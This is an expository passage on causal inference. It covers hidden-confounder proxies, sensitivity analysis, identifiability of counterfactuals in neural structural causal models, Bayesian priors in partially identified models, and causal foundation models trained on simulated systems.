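Proxies offer a better chance of dealing with a hidden confounder. In the exercise example, suppose that we also have two noisy measures of health, P₁ and P₂. They are related to exercise, mood and each other only through health. If all the relations are linear, the effect of exercise is

b = [Cov(X, Y) Cov(P₁, P₂) − Cov(P₂, Y) Cov(P₁, X)] / [Var(X) Cov(P₁, P₂) − Cov(P₁, X) Cov(P₂, X)]

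Suppose each proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with health. If health drives both exercise and mood, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.64 − 0.566 × 0.566, which is zero. If health affects neither, the proxies are unrelated to exercise and mood, and the formula gives 0.5. With the proxies, we can therefore distinguish two models that we could not tell apart from exercise and mood alone.

*Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (2017) tried to extend this to complicated data with a neural network called the causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE). One part of the network estimates the hidden cause from a person's proxies, treatment and outcome. Another part is trained to reconstruct all three from that estimate. Analysts then adjust for the hidden cause as if they had measured it. The paper reported that CEVAE was more robust to hidden confounding than earlier methods.

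Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, tested CEVAE on data for which they knew the true effects. It did well when everything was linear and normal, and they proved that a simple version gives the right answer in that case. But when they gave a linear version one more hidden dimension than it needed, some starting values led to a wrong effect, even though the fit was indistinguishable from the correct model's.

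| Test data | Result |
|---|---|
| All variables yes-or-no | Settled on a wrong effect, though a known formula approached the right one |
| Near-copies of the proxies added | Adjusted for the proxies themselves and ignored the hidden cause |
| Infant health study, one covariate hidden | Same failure as with copied proxies |
| Records of twins | Did not approach the right effect |

The copied proxies caused trouble because CEVAE's training objective now counted reconstruction of the same information twice. Halving the weight on the proxies fixed this. Lowering it further gave wrong answers again, and near zero the network returned the unadjusted effect. In a test with images as proxies, a weight of 0.05 gave almost exactly the right effect, while 0.1 and 0.01 did not. Rissanen and Marttinen could recognise the best weight because they had created the data and knew the true effect, which someone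 studying real patients would not know. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) likewise found that CEVAE could not reliably recover the hidden confounder in fairly simple artificial data.

### When the shape is known

Functional form can still be legitimate evidence if it comes from knowledge of the subject. Ogburn and colleagues accept that factor models can control confounding in genetics when the confounding comes from family structure, because relatives share many genes and the model can be used to identify who is related to whom. An engineer may also know the distribution of an instrument's errors from years of calibration.

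*What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) establishes exactly which assumptions of this kind are enough. The analyst specifies which outcome distributions are possible and how treatment might depend on the outcome. The average effect is identified if and only if all allowed combinations that produce the same data also have the same average outcome.

Suppose everyone's chance of treatment is between 10% and 90% but may depend in any way on how they would fare. This can make some outcomes up to nine times more common, relative to others, among treated patients. If two candidate distributions differ by more than a factor of nine somewhere, hidden selection can't make them look the same. Normal distributions with different means always differ by more than this far enough out in their tails, so assuming normality identifies the average effect, whatever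 form the confounding takes within those limits. Cai and colleagues show that the same is true of some other families, such as Laplace and Pareto distributions.

How far out the data must reach depends on how far apart the means are. For normal distributions with means of 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the ratio passes nine at 2.7, which a large study will reach. If the means are 0 and 0.1, it doesn't pass nine until about 22 standard deviations, and no study will include anyone that far out. Cai and colleagues therefore need stronger conditions for estimation than for identification. Their theorem establishes what knowledge would be sufficient, but few people know the distribution of an outcome that precisely.

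They also apply their condition to cases where a cut-off decides treatment, such as a scholarship for everyone above a certain test score. The average effect across all scores is identified if average outcomes are polynomial functions of the score, because a polynomial's values on one side of the cut-off determine it everywhere. But we then have to trust the polynomial for students far from the cut-off, where no one with a similar score gets the other treatment.

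### Asking how strong the confounding would have to be

Sensitivity analysis avoids having to know the hidden cause. Researchers vary the strength of possible confounding and report when the conclusion would change.

In a famous early example from 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues examined the suggestion by Ronald Fisher and other scientists that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers. If smoking had no effect, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. For instance, if 10% of non-smokers carried it, at least 90% of smokers would have to. Cai and colleagues recount that such a large difference seemed unlikely, which strengthened the case that smoking was harmful.

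The argument works because the relative risk is so large. If a drug's users had 1.4 times the recovery rate of non-users, a hidden cause 1.4 times as common among users would be easy to imagine. Cornfield's condition is also only a minimum. A gene nine times as common among smokers can't explain a ninefold difference unless nearly all cases occur in people who carry it.

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, takes both requirements into account. Suppose a hidden cause is r times as common among treated people and multiplies the risk of the outcome by s. It can then inflate a relative risk by a factor of at most

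rs / (r + s − 1)

As s grows, this approaches r, which is Cornfield's condition. To get the E-value, we set r and s equal and ask how large they must be to explain the whole relative risk (RR):

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a relative risk of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. A hidden cause could fully explain the result if it were 3.41 times as common among treated people and multiplied the risk by 3.41. If one of these ratios were only 2.5, the other would have to be 6.

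The formula has the advantage of making no assumption about the functional form of the hidden cause. But its only input is the relative risk, so if two studies both report a relative risk of 2, they get the same E-value of 3.41, even if one carefully adjusted for fifty confounders and the other adjusted for none. Whether a hidden cause of that strength is plausible depends on the subject and can't be determined from the E-value.

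The E-value also covers only confounding that exaggerates an effect. In the earlier example where doctors gave the drug mostly to severe cases, the observed relative risk is 1.41 (42.4% against 30%), with an E-value of 2.2. The true relative risk is 2.3, because severity hides most of the benefit, but a reader might conclude from the E-value that moderate confounding could have created the benefit.

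For linear regression, Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett proposed in 2020 to describe a hidden cause by two partial R-squared values. One is the share of the variation in treatment that it explains, and the other is the share of the variation in the outcome left over after accounting for treatment. (If the regression includes covariates, both shares refer to what the covariates leave unexplained.) The slope is then wrong by

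(SD of leftover outcome / SD of leftover treatment) × √(R²_Y × R²_X / (1 − R²_X))

In the exercise example, the standard deviations are 0.87 and 1. If health drives both variables, it explains half of the variation in exercise and a third of the leftover variation in mood. The formula gives an error of 0.5, which is the entire slope. A hidden cause that explained the same share of each would need to explain 43% to produce the same error.

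Researchers can compare that 43% with what a recorded covariate explains and conclude, for example, that a hidden cause would need to be three times as strong as income. This comparison is more informative than the percentage alone, but it is useful only if hidden causes resemble recorded ones. The most important cause may be missing from the data because it is hard to measure. The formula also concerns the slope of a linear regression, which may not be the effect of interest if the true relation is curved.

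Models by Paul Rosenbaum and Zhiqiang Tan limit how much hidden causes can affect who gets treated. In a version of Tan's model, the limit is the factor by which a patient's odds of treatment can change once we know how they would fare with the drug, or without it. Here is what different limits imply for the drug that doctors gave mostly to severe cases, if nobody had recorded severity:

| Odds of treatment can change by a factor of up to | Average effect |
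|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 12 points |
| 1.5 | −2 to 27 points |
| 2 | −13 to 34 points |
| 3 | −25 to 42 points |
| No limit | −44 to 56 points |

Readers with different views of the doctors can each find their own answer in the table, but it doesn't help them choose a row. The true factor in this example is 2.5, because 30% of untreated patients recovered, while only 12% of treated patients would have recovered without the drug. An analyst without the severity records couldn't have calculated the 12%.

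### When the data seem to measure the confounding

A sensitivity parameter is supposed to be one the data can't determine. If a program reports an estimate and a margin of error for it, they almost certainly come from the model's assumed functional form.

Suppose an analyst of the exercise data assumes that the hidden cause is a yes-or-no trait, such as having a chronic illness, and that the other errors are normal. If the trait affected exercise, the distribution of exercise would be a mixture of two normal curves with different centres. Such a mixture can't be exactly normal, but the recorded distribution is. The program will therefore estimate that the trait has no effect on exercise, so that there is no confounding, and that exercise improves mood by 0.5. With more data, its margin of error will shrink towards zero. The program will give the same estimate, with the same shrinking margin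 of error, even if the data came from the model in which exercise has no effect on mood, because health is normally distributed in that model and the analyst assumed a yes-or-no trait.

Refitting the model with a different distribution for the hidden cause or the errors can reveal that the answer came from the assumed distribution. If a normally distributed hidden cause fits just as well but leaves the effect undetermined, the yes-or-no assumption produced the 0.5. Similar answers from several distributions are weaker evidence, since the analyst may not have tried one that gives a different answer. D'Amour points out that margins of error calculated under one form may not reflect uncertainty about which form is right.

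## Counterfactuals from trained neural models

Since about 2020, researchers have trained neural networks to act as the equations of a structural causal model, and used them to calculate what would have happened to a particular person under a different treatment. Many equations can fit the same data perfectly but give different answers for that person, and which of them a network learns depends on its architecture and training. The answer can therefore depend on these choices, even though networks can approximate almost any function and so seem to free analysts from assuming that relations are linear or errors are normal.

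### Infer, change, recompute

Pearl divides the calculation of a counterfactual into three steps:

1. **Abduction:** infer the person's error term from what we observed.
2. **Action:** set the treatment to its new value.
3. **Prediction:** recompute the outcome from the new treatment and the same error term.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, use a test case about handwritten digits. The brightness Y of a digit depends on the thickness X of its strokes and an error term U:

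Y = 64 + 191 × σ(0.5U + 2X − 5)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. For a digit with thickness 2 and brightness 136, solving the equation gives a U of about 1. If the thickness had been 3 and U had stayed the same, the brightness would have been about 220.

Researchers with real data don't know the equation that generated it. In 2020, Nick Pawlowski, Daniel Coelho de Castro and Ben Glocker proposed learning it with a neural network. This can be a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns random errors into realistic outcomes. Abduction then consists of running the network backwards to recover the errors. Other designs train a second network to estimate the error term. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman objected that this work did not analyse whether the counterfactuals were identified. Training only makes the generated data resemble the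 real data, so two equations that generate the same data fit equally well.

### A shift or a flip

Their counterexample needs only a coin toss for the treatment X and an error term U spread evenly between 0 and 1. Treated people have Y = U. For untreated people there are two candidate equations:

- **Shift:** Y = U − 1
- **Flip:** Y = −U

Under either equation, untreated outcomes are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the average effect of treatment is 1. The shift gives everyone an effect of 1, while the flip gives each person an effect of 2U, which ranges from 0 to 2. An untreated person with an outcome of −0.2 would have had an outcome of 0.8 with treatment under the shift, but 0.2 under the flip.

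Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested what a real method does with such data. They used CausalNF, a flow-based method that Adrián Javaloy and colleagues published in 2023, on a chain of three variables:

X = U₁

Y = U₂ if X ≥ 0; otherwise U₂ − 1 (shift) or −U₂ (flip)

Z = Y + U₃

If U₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, as in the original counterexample, the two versions have the same observational distribution. Poinsot and colleagues trained CausalNF on each and compared its counterfactuals with the true ones, which they could calculate from the equations they had written. They then repeated the experiment with a shift or flip in the equation for Z as well. The errors below are root-mean-square averages over five runs.

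| System that generated the data | Counterfactual error |
|---|---|
| Shift in Y | 0.158 |
| Flip in Y | 0.583 |
| Shift in Y and Z | 0.147 |
| Flip in Y and Z | 1.037 |

No method could have done well on both versions, since nothing in the data distinguishes them. CausalNF learned the shift every time, and its error varied by only about 0.01 between runs. (A model that had learned the shift perfectly would get Y wrong by 0.577 on the flip data whenever X changed sign, which is close to the reported error.) An analyst who retrained the network several times to check its answer would therefore have found that the runs agreed, even if the answer was wrong.

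Poinsot and colleagues call the shift the simpler structure. A more specific explanation is that flows of this kind can only learn equations that increase in their own error term. Braun, Daoud and Peña (2026), in *Symmetries of Counterfactuals*, describe them as implementing "triangular monotone maps". The shift increases in U₂ for every value of X, but the flip decreases in U₂ when X is negative, so the architecture probably ruled out the flip before training began.

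A method can still work when its assumptions are broken. CausalNF also assumes that each error term can be recovered exactly. In another test, Poinsot and colleagues passed the errors through a sine wave, so that many different errors produced the same value. Counterfactual accuracy did not suffer, because the equations only added this value to the other terms, so it didn't matter which of the possible errors the network inferred.

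### One error term that always pushes the same way

If the true equation increases in a single error term at every value of the treatment, the counterfactuals are identified. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove this for continuous outcomes, and credit an earlier proof to Chaochao Lu and colleagues in 2020. Under this assumption, the error term determines a person's rank, so the rank is the same with and without treatment. Two networks that satisfy the assumption and fit the data must therefore give the same counterfactual, even if they measure the error on different scales.

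To rely on this result, we need to know the causal graph in advance. We also need to know that there is no hidden confounding, that one number captures everything else about a person that matters, and that a higher value of that number never lowers the outcome under any treatment. The last two assumptions amount to the rank preservation discussed earlier. We can't establish them from the data, because the flip fits just as well as the shift. For a yes-or-no outcome, the same kind of equation implies that a patient recovers whenever U exceeds some threshold. In the running trial, the threshold would be lower with treatment, so a network with this architecture would predict that the drug harms nobody.

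*CAFE* (2026) proves that if we know the graph and every equation adds its error term, as in Y = f(X) + U, any two models that fit the data can differ only by constants. These constants cancel when we calculate a counterfactual, so both models give the same counterfactuals.

### Several outcomes at once

Ranks are harder to define when the outcome has several parts, like the pixels of an image or two blood measurements. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman show why with two independent standard normal error terms, which form a round cloud when plotted. Rotating the cloud only for treated patients doesn't change the distribution of the data in either group, but it changes which treated outcome goes with which untreated one.

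Suppose a trial records two measurements per patient, A and B, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are uncorrelated in untreated patients and have a correlation of 0.8 in treated patients. One untreated patient has A = 1 and B = 0. The table shows four answers for what this patient's measurements would have been with treatment, all from models that exactly reproduce the distribution of measurements in both arms.

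| Assumption | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular, A before B | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Triangular, B before A | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Optimal transport, equal errors | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Optimal transport, A's error twice as spread out | 0.96 | 0.59 |

A triangular model puts the two measurements in order. The first depends only on its own error term, the second depends on both error terms, and each increases with its own error term. The model gives one counterfactual answer for each ordering, but measurements of a patient's blood have no natural order, and neither do the pixels of an image.

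De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, avoid choosing an order by assuming that the equation turns error terms into outcomes while moving them the smallest possible total squared distance. This is the same as preserving ranks when there is one outcome, and it excludes needless rotations when there are several. They prove that, under some technical conditions, exactly one such equation fits the data for a given distribution of the errors.

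An analyst would have to know that distribution and the causal graph in advance, and know that there is no hidden confounding. The answer can change with the error distribution, as the last two rows of the table illustrate and Braun and colleagues prove by counterexample. Triangular models don't have this problem. The analyst would also need a reason to believe that the real mechanism takes the shortest route. It is hard to see why a drug's effects would follow that rule, though it may be a sensible convention for editing a picture as little as possible.

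Braun and colleagues found a way to test such assumptions using covariates. They assume that a covariate is related to a patient's hidden state but doesn't affect the outcome in any other way. If an equation is right, the error terms inferred from it for patients with the same covariate value should have the same distribution in both arms of a trial. In a simulated example with two outcomes, a patient's counterfactual could take any value without covariates, two values with two covariate groups, and only one with four. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) had already shown that enough variation of this kind can identify counterfactuals when the treatment is continuous.

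They applied the test to a trial that gave HIV patients zidovudine alone or with didanosine. The outcomes were counts of CD4 and CD8 immune cells after 20 weeks, and the covariates were the same counts before treatment. Two triangular models and an optimal-transport model passed. A model that reversed one of the error terms in one arm failed (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁰). The test couldn't detect rotations of 10 degrees or less, so at least some of the models that passed may be wrong.

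In this trial, the choice of model hardly matters for most patients. The triangular and optimal-transport predictions typically differed by 0.15 standard deviations, and all three models predicted that adding didanosine would raise almost everyone's CD4 count. But the test depends on the assumption that the earlier counts don't directly affect the later ones, and passing the test doesn't verify that assumption.

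### Equations that change direction

Sometimes we have good reason to think an equation is not monotone. For example, when a robot arm pushes a door, the same small disturbance might help or hinder the push depending on the angle of contact. Tan and colleagues, whose sign-flip example appeared earlier, look for a condition that allows such reversals and still identifies counterfactuals.

If two models fit the same data and each has equations that let us recover the errors exactly, then for any value of the causes we can translate an error in one model into the corresponding error in the other. Tan and colleagues prove that if this translation is the same at every value of the causes, the models agree on every counterfactual. For example, converting all the errors from inches to centimetres changes no counterfactual. In their sign-flip example, the translation reverses the error's sign only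 when X is negative, so the two models give different counterfactuals.

Their condition is hard to use because it requires a constant translation to *every* rival that fits the data. From any equation with a continuous error term, we can build a rival that fits perfectly by reversing the ranking of the errors at some values of the treatment but not others. The translation to this rival depends on the treatment. So the condition can hold only if we have already excluded such rivals, for instance because we know from the geometry of the door where the direction changes.

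Tan and colleagues built a network with a switch for the direction of each equation. In simulated systems with abrupt reversals, its mean squared counterfactual error was 0.16, compared with 0.73 for three methods without a switch. If the error terms were symmetric, the network couldn't have learned which way to set the switch from observational data alone, so any success in that case must have come from its design or from other information. On a simulated door, across three runs, it was right 96% of the time about whether a different action would have succeeded, compared with 71% for a flow model and 55% for a transformer. On a pushing task with few reversals, it was right 56% of the time, and a simple linear model was right 75% of the time.

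### Categories and words

For outcomes that fall into categories, a common choice is the Gumbel-max model, which Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed for counterfactuals in 2019. Each category k gets a score

log pₖ + Gₖ

where pₖ is its probability under the given treatment and Gₖ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The outcome is the category with the highest score. The Gumbel distribution has the convenient property that each category then wins with probability exactly pₖ. To get a counterfactual, we infer which values of G could have produced the observed outcome, and then keep them while changing the probabilities.

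Oberst and Sontag wanted counterfactuals to be *stable*, meaning that if a patient had outcome i, a different treatment should produce outcome j only if it makes j more likely relative to i. The Gumbel-max model guarantees this because if i had a higher score than j, and the new treatment raises log pᵢ by at least as much as log pⱼ, then i still has the higher score.

When there are only two categories, stability is the same as monotonicity, so the model says that nobody in the running trial was harmed. With three or more it no longer determines the answer. In the earlier three-level example, 50% of untreated patients have no recovery, 30% partial and 20% full, while the treated figures are 30%, 30% and 40%. Three stable mechanisms give:

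| Mechanism | None to partial | Partial to full | None to full | Total helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random number, categories in order of recovery | 20% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Gumbel-max | 5% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| One random number, categories ordered partial, none, full | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

The mechanisms with one random number lay the categories end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with lengths equal to their probabilities, and pick whichever category the number lands in. For the Gumbel-max model, the share of people who have outcome i under both treatments is

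1 / Σₖ max(pₖ/pᵢ, qₖ/qᵢ)

where p and q are the untreated and treated probabilities. For partial recovery this is 1 / (1.67 + 1 + 1.33), or 25%. All three mechanisms are stable and match the trial, so the 25% total comes from the Gumbel distribution.

Researchers have since applied the Gumbel-max model to text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and separate code picks one at random. In 2024, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues used Gumbel-max counterfactuals to ask how a given passage would have read if someone had altered the language model but the random draws had stayed the same. We can also ask how it would have read with a different prompt.

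Suppose that changing a prompt alters the probabilities of three words from 50%, 30% and 20% to 30%, 30% and 40%. If the original text contained the first word, the probability that the new prompt would have produced the third is 0%, 30% or 40%, depending on which of the table's three mechanisms we assume. Gumbel-max has the advantage of not requiring the words to be ordered, since they have no natural order.

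With a language model, unlike with patients, we can look up the true mechanism, because a programmer wrote the code that picks the words. If that code adds Gumbel noise to each score, the Gumbel-max counterfactual is correct. If it instead draws one random number and goes through the vocabulary, adding up probabilities until the total passes that number, a different counterfactual is correct. If the program saved its random numbers, we can rerun it with those numbers and the new prompt.

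### Training two networks to disagree

Training neural networks can also show that a question has no single answer. In *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022) train two networks with the same causal graph. Both must fit the data, but one maximizes the estimand and the other minimizes it. If they arrive at the same value, the estimand is identified. For the share harmed in the running trial, the maximizing network should arrive at model B, with 21%, and the minimizing network at model A, with zero, which would mean that the share is not identified.

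Xia and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, this procedure always gives the right answer for variables with finitely many values. In practice, the model is trained both to fit the data and to push the estimand up or down, with less weight on the push as training proceeds. A statistical test then checks whether the two final values differ.

Xia and colleagues tested their method on 32 combinations of graph, estimand and data. They trained one version to generate data that a second network couldn't tell from real data, and another to maximise the likelihood of the data. The first was more accurate on average. The likelihood version did slightly better when the estimand was identified but much worse when it wasn't, apparently because it tended to classify every estimand as identified. The researchers warn that wrongly treating an estimand as identified is the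 more dangerous mistake, since the analyst will then use a number that is probably wrong.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman use a similar check for individual counterfactuals. They train one network normally, then train another to fit the data equally well while producing counterfactuals as different as possible from the first network's. For the brightness of digits, the fit got worse as soon as they encouraged any difference, as it should for an identified quantity. For a system with two error terms, the fit stayed good until the counterfactuals differed by about as much as the intervention typically changed the outcome.

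Such checks search only among models that the architecture allows. Two flows that can learn only increasing equations would give the same counterfactuals for the shift-or-flip data, and the analyst would conclude that the counterfactuals were identified. That conclusion would hold only if the true equations were increasing, an assumption the analyst might not know the architecture had made.

Optimisation is the other difficulty. Zhu, Amruth and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*, tested networks on problems where they could work out the true range by other means. In one, the average effect could be anything from −0.427 to 0.361:

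| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| True range | −0.427 | 0.361 |
| Trained networks, used directly | −0.450 | 0.388 |
| Extrapolation | −0.430 | 0.363 |

The directly trained networks gave too wide a range because pushing the estimand up or down made them fit the data slightly less well. A very weak push should fix this, but it made training unreliable. Zhu and colleagues show that, for small pushes, the estimand changes linearly with the strength of the push. They therefore train networks at four moderate strengths in each direction and extrapolate linearly to zero strength.

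Across four types of problem, the new method's average error at each end of the range was between 0.01 and 0.03. Two earlier neural methods had errors of 0.04 to 0.19, and became less accurate when given larger networks. The new method works only for variables with finitely many values, and took about five and a half minutes on a small problem. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) proposes estimating the range with a single network trained in advance on simulated causal models, instead of training new networks for every problem.

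## Separating what the data say from what the prior says

A Bayesian analysis assigns probabilities to the values in an identified range, which the range alone doesn't give us. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the models the analyst considers possible, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. In our example trial, the posterior for the share of patients helped has a mean and a 95% interval like any other, even though the data only narrow that share to between 28% and 49%.

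### Which part the data update

To see where the extra detail comes from, we divide the unknowns into two parts. Let φ stand for everything that affects the distribution of the data, which in the running trial is the two recovery rates. Let ψ stand for the rest, which is the share harmed. Any prior over both can be written as

p(φ, ψ) = p(φ) × p(ψ | φ)

Models with the same recovery rates give every possible trial result D the same probability, whatever share they say is harmed. So p(D | φ, ψ) = p(D | φ), and Bayes's rule gives

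p(φ, ψ | D) = [p(D | φ) p(φ) / p(D)] × p(ψ | φ) = p(φ | D) × p(ψ | φ)

The data appear only in the first factor. The second factor is the prior for the share harmed, given the recovery rates, and it stays the same however many patients are observed. The proofs in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* express this in terms of models: if several models imply the same data distribution, their relative weights are the same as in the prior at every sample size.

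With unlimited data, we know that the recovery rates are 49% and 21%, and only p(ψ | φ) is left. Here is what three priors then imply:

| Prior | Share helped | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| All lists of four response-type shares equally likely | Spread evenly from 28% to 49%, with a mean of 38.5% | Spread evenly from 0% to 21%, with a mean of 10.5% |
| Potential outcomes independent | 38.7% | 10.7% |
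| No harm possible | 28% | 0% |

The first row follows because the lists that fit the trial form a straight line from model A to model B, and a uniform prior has the same density all along that line. All three priors include a model that fits the data perfectly, so we can't use fit to choose among the priors.

The first two priors have nearly the same mean only because about half of treated patients recover, so their agreement is not evidence that 38.6% is robust. Independence puts harm at 51% of its maximum because 51% of treated patients don't recover, and the uniform prior puts it at 50% of the maximum on average.

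An analyst can also narrow the answer by accident. The usual prior for a list of shares is the Dirichlet distribution, which has a concentration setting. A setting of 1 gives the uniform prior. A setting of 10 keeps the average share of each response type at 25% but puts more prior weight on lists close to that average. With unlimited data, the 95% interval for the share helped under this prior runs from about 34% to 43%, less than half the width of the identified range.

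### Finding the prior in the output

A common check is to plot the prior and the posterior for the same quantity. If the curves coincide, the data added nothing, but they can differ a lot even when the quantity is unidentified. Under the uniform prior, the share helped can be anything from 0% to 100% before the trial and must lie between 28% and 49% afterwards. Under independence, a broad prior becomes a spike at 38.7%. The exact value within the range comes from the independence assumption, although the plot makes it look like strong evidence from the trial.

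A more informative check is to draw many models from the prior, keep those with recovery rates close to 49% and 21%, and plot the share helped among them. Any spread that remains comes from the prior. A spike can mean either that the data determine this share or that the prior ties it to the recovery rates, for example by assuming independence.

Rerunning the analysis with several priors can resolve the ambiguity, but only if the priors differ in p(ψ | φ). An analyst who tries ten priors for the recovery rates but always assumes independence will get 38.7% each time.

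Bayesian model comparison can't choose between the priors either. Suppose the independence prior makes all pairs of recovery rates equally likely, while the no-harm prior makes all lists of the three remaining shares equally likely. The trial will then favour no harm by about 2 to 1, because the no-harm prior excludes every pair of rates in which the drug lowers recovery and so puts twice as much weight on each pair that remains. More patients won't move the odds beyond 2 to 1, and if both priors gave the recovery rates the same distribution, the odds would be even.

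Another check is whether the uncertainty keeps shrinking as the sample grows. Here are approximate posterior standard deviations for the running trial under the uniform prior, in percentage points:

| Patients per arm | Average effect | Share helped |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 6.1 |

As data accumulate, the uncertainty about the average effect falls towards zero, while the uncertainty about the share helped stops falling at 6.1 points. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* proves a similar result for a class of economic models. The posterior density falls to zero exponentially fast outside the identified region but stays above some positive level inside it. An interval that stops shrinking is therefore a clear warning that the data do not identify the quantity. Because the independence prior can also make an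 interval keep shrinking, continued shrinking is only weak evidence that the data do identify it.

Software can distort the answer further. *IV-ICL* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard sampling methods are slow to explore the range of models that fit the data equally well, and that variational inference, a faster approximation, tends to settle on one part of that range. The result can be a narrow interval that neither the data nor the prior supports.

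All of these checks are easier if the unidentified part has its own parameter. Thomas Richardson, Robin Evans and James Robins recommended this in 2011 under the name "transparent parametrisation". Dawid and Senn come close to it for the running trial. They use two parameters that the trial determines, the average effect τ = 0.28 and the sum of the recovery rates minus one, ρ = −0.30. Their slack variable ξ (helped + harmed) can then be anywhere from |τ| to 1 − |ρ|. We can go one step further and record only how far along that range it lies:

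ξ = |τ| + u × (1 − |ρ| − |τ|)

Here u runs from 0 to 1, and the share harmed is 0.21u. Model A has u = 0, model B has u = 1, and independence implies u = 0.51. If the prior for u doesn't depend on the recovery rates, its prior and posterior are the same curve at every sample size, so a plot of the two immediately shows that the data don't inform u. Readers who disagree with the analyst can also insert their own value of u. However, as Balazadeh and colleagues note, someone has to work out such a parametrisation by hand for each new problem.

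### Intervals that stop short of the ends

Under the uniform prior, the central 95% interval for the share helped runs from 28.5% to 48.5% with unlimited data. It excludes a strip at each end of the identified range, although the data rule out neither. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that this happens in a broad class of models. In large samples, Bayesian highest-posterior-density sets exclude parts of the estimated identified range, whereas frequentist confidence sets extend beyond its ends.

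If the drug harms nobody, and so helps 28% of patients, the 95% interval from the uniform prior will almost always miss the true share in a large enough trial. The 95% is correct only as an average over the prior. If we drew many drugs at random from the prior and ran a trial of each, 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. Anyone who reports such an interval should therefore also report the identified range.

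An analyst can instead construct an interval that contains the *whole range* with 95% probability. The proof of the coverage theorem in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* relies on such intervals, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to an ordinary 95% interval for the share itself.

Many Bayesians don't regard any of this as a defect. The statistician Dennis Lindley held that a lack of identification causes Bayesians no real difficulty, because they can always calculate a posterior from a proper prior. Paul Gustafson has argued that in partially identified models, the posterior's shape inside the range can provide useful information that the bounds alone leave out.

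They have a point when the prior is based on real knowledge. Suppose the drug can prevent a recovery only by causing an allergic reaction, and earlier studies found such reactions in 1% to 3% of patients. It would be silly to ignore this and report that the drug might harm 21%. A prior based on those studies puts the share harmed at no more than 3% and the share helped between 28% and 31%. But these narrow ranges come from the allergy studies, so the report should cite them as evidence. If this prior were wrong, the trial couldn't correct it, but other data might. For example, the earlier blood test, which put harm between 4% and 9%, would contradict it.

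### Networks trained on simulated systems

The prior is harder to see in a new kind of software that answers causal questions about datasets it has never encountered. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, describe how developers train it:

1. Draw a structural causal model at random from a simulator.
2. Generate a dataset from that model, containing only what a researcher would observe.
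3. Intervene in the simulated system to find the right answer to a causal question.
4. Give the network the dataset and adjust its weights so that it assigns the right answer a higher probability.

After many rounds of training, the developers freeze the weights. A user then supplies a real dataset and gets a distribution of answers in one pass. Stith and colleagues say this compresses much of the usual workflow, such as choosing which variables to adjust for, and makes causal analysis easier for non-experts.

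The simulator acts as the prior. In training, the network scores best when the probability it gives each answer matches how often that answer was right among simulated systems with similar data. That frequency is the Bayesian posterior. If the simulator draws the shares of the four response types uniformly, an ideal network given a very large version of the running trial will spread its probability for the share helped evenly between 28% and 49%. If the simulator never generates harm, the network will report 28%. More training only brings the network closer to the posterior for its simulator.

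Stith and colleagues compare three early models, which differ in the systems their developers simulated:

| Model | Simulated systems |
|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Systems with and without unmeasured confounding |
| CausalPFN | Only systems without unmeasured confounding |
| CausalFM | Separate networks for three sets of assumptions, each of which identifies the effect |

If nobody recorded severity for the drug that doctors gave mostly to severe cases, an ideal network trained like CausalPFN would settle on the raw difference of 12.4 points instead of the true 28, and its interval would shrink towards zero width. One trained like Do-PFN would remain uncertain, but the shape of its uncertainty would depend on how strong the hidden causes in its simulator usually were.

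Do-PFN predicts the outcome itself, which can hide this uncertainty. If the outcome is whether a patient recovers, a predicted 50% chance of recovery could mean that the recovery rate is certainly 50%, or that it is equally likely to be 20% or 80%.

*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025), which introduces CausalFM, argues against simulators like Do-PFN's. It proves that if a simulator includes systems that violate the identifying assumptions, the estimate can't converge to the true effect, even with unlimited data, unless the violations happen to cancel out on average. This is a good reason to exclude such systems if we know the assumptions hold. But a hospital's records may still be confounded even if the simulator excludes confounding. Ma and colleagues leave it to users to judge from their knowledge of the subject whether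 the assumptions hold, and recommend sensitivity analysis when users suspect they don't.

In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested all three models on 40 simulated systems. They kept each system and its true effects fixed and changed only which variables the models could use. None of the three was consistently best, and most methods made larger errors when the researchers hid a confounder. When they reversed the confounder's influence on the outcome without changing the treatment effect, CausalPFN's estimates changed anyway. When they doubled the treatment effect, Do-PFN's estimates tracked the change poorly.

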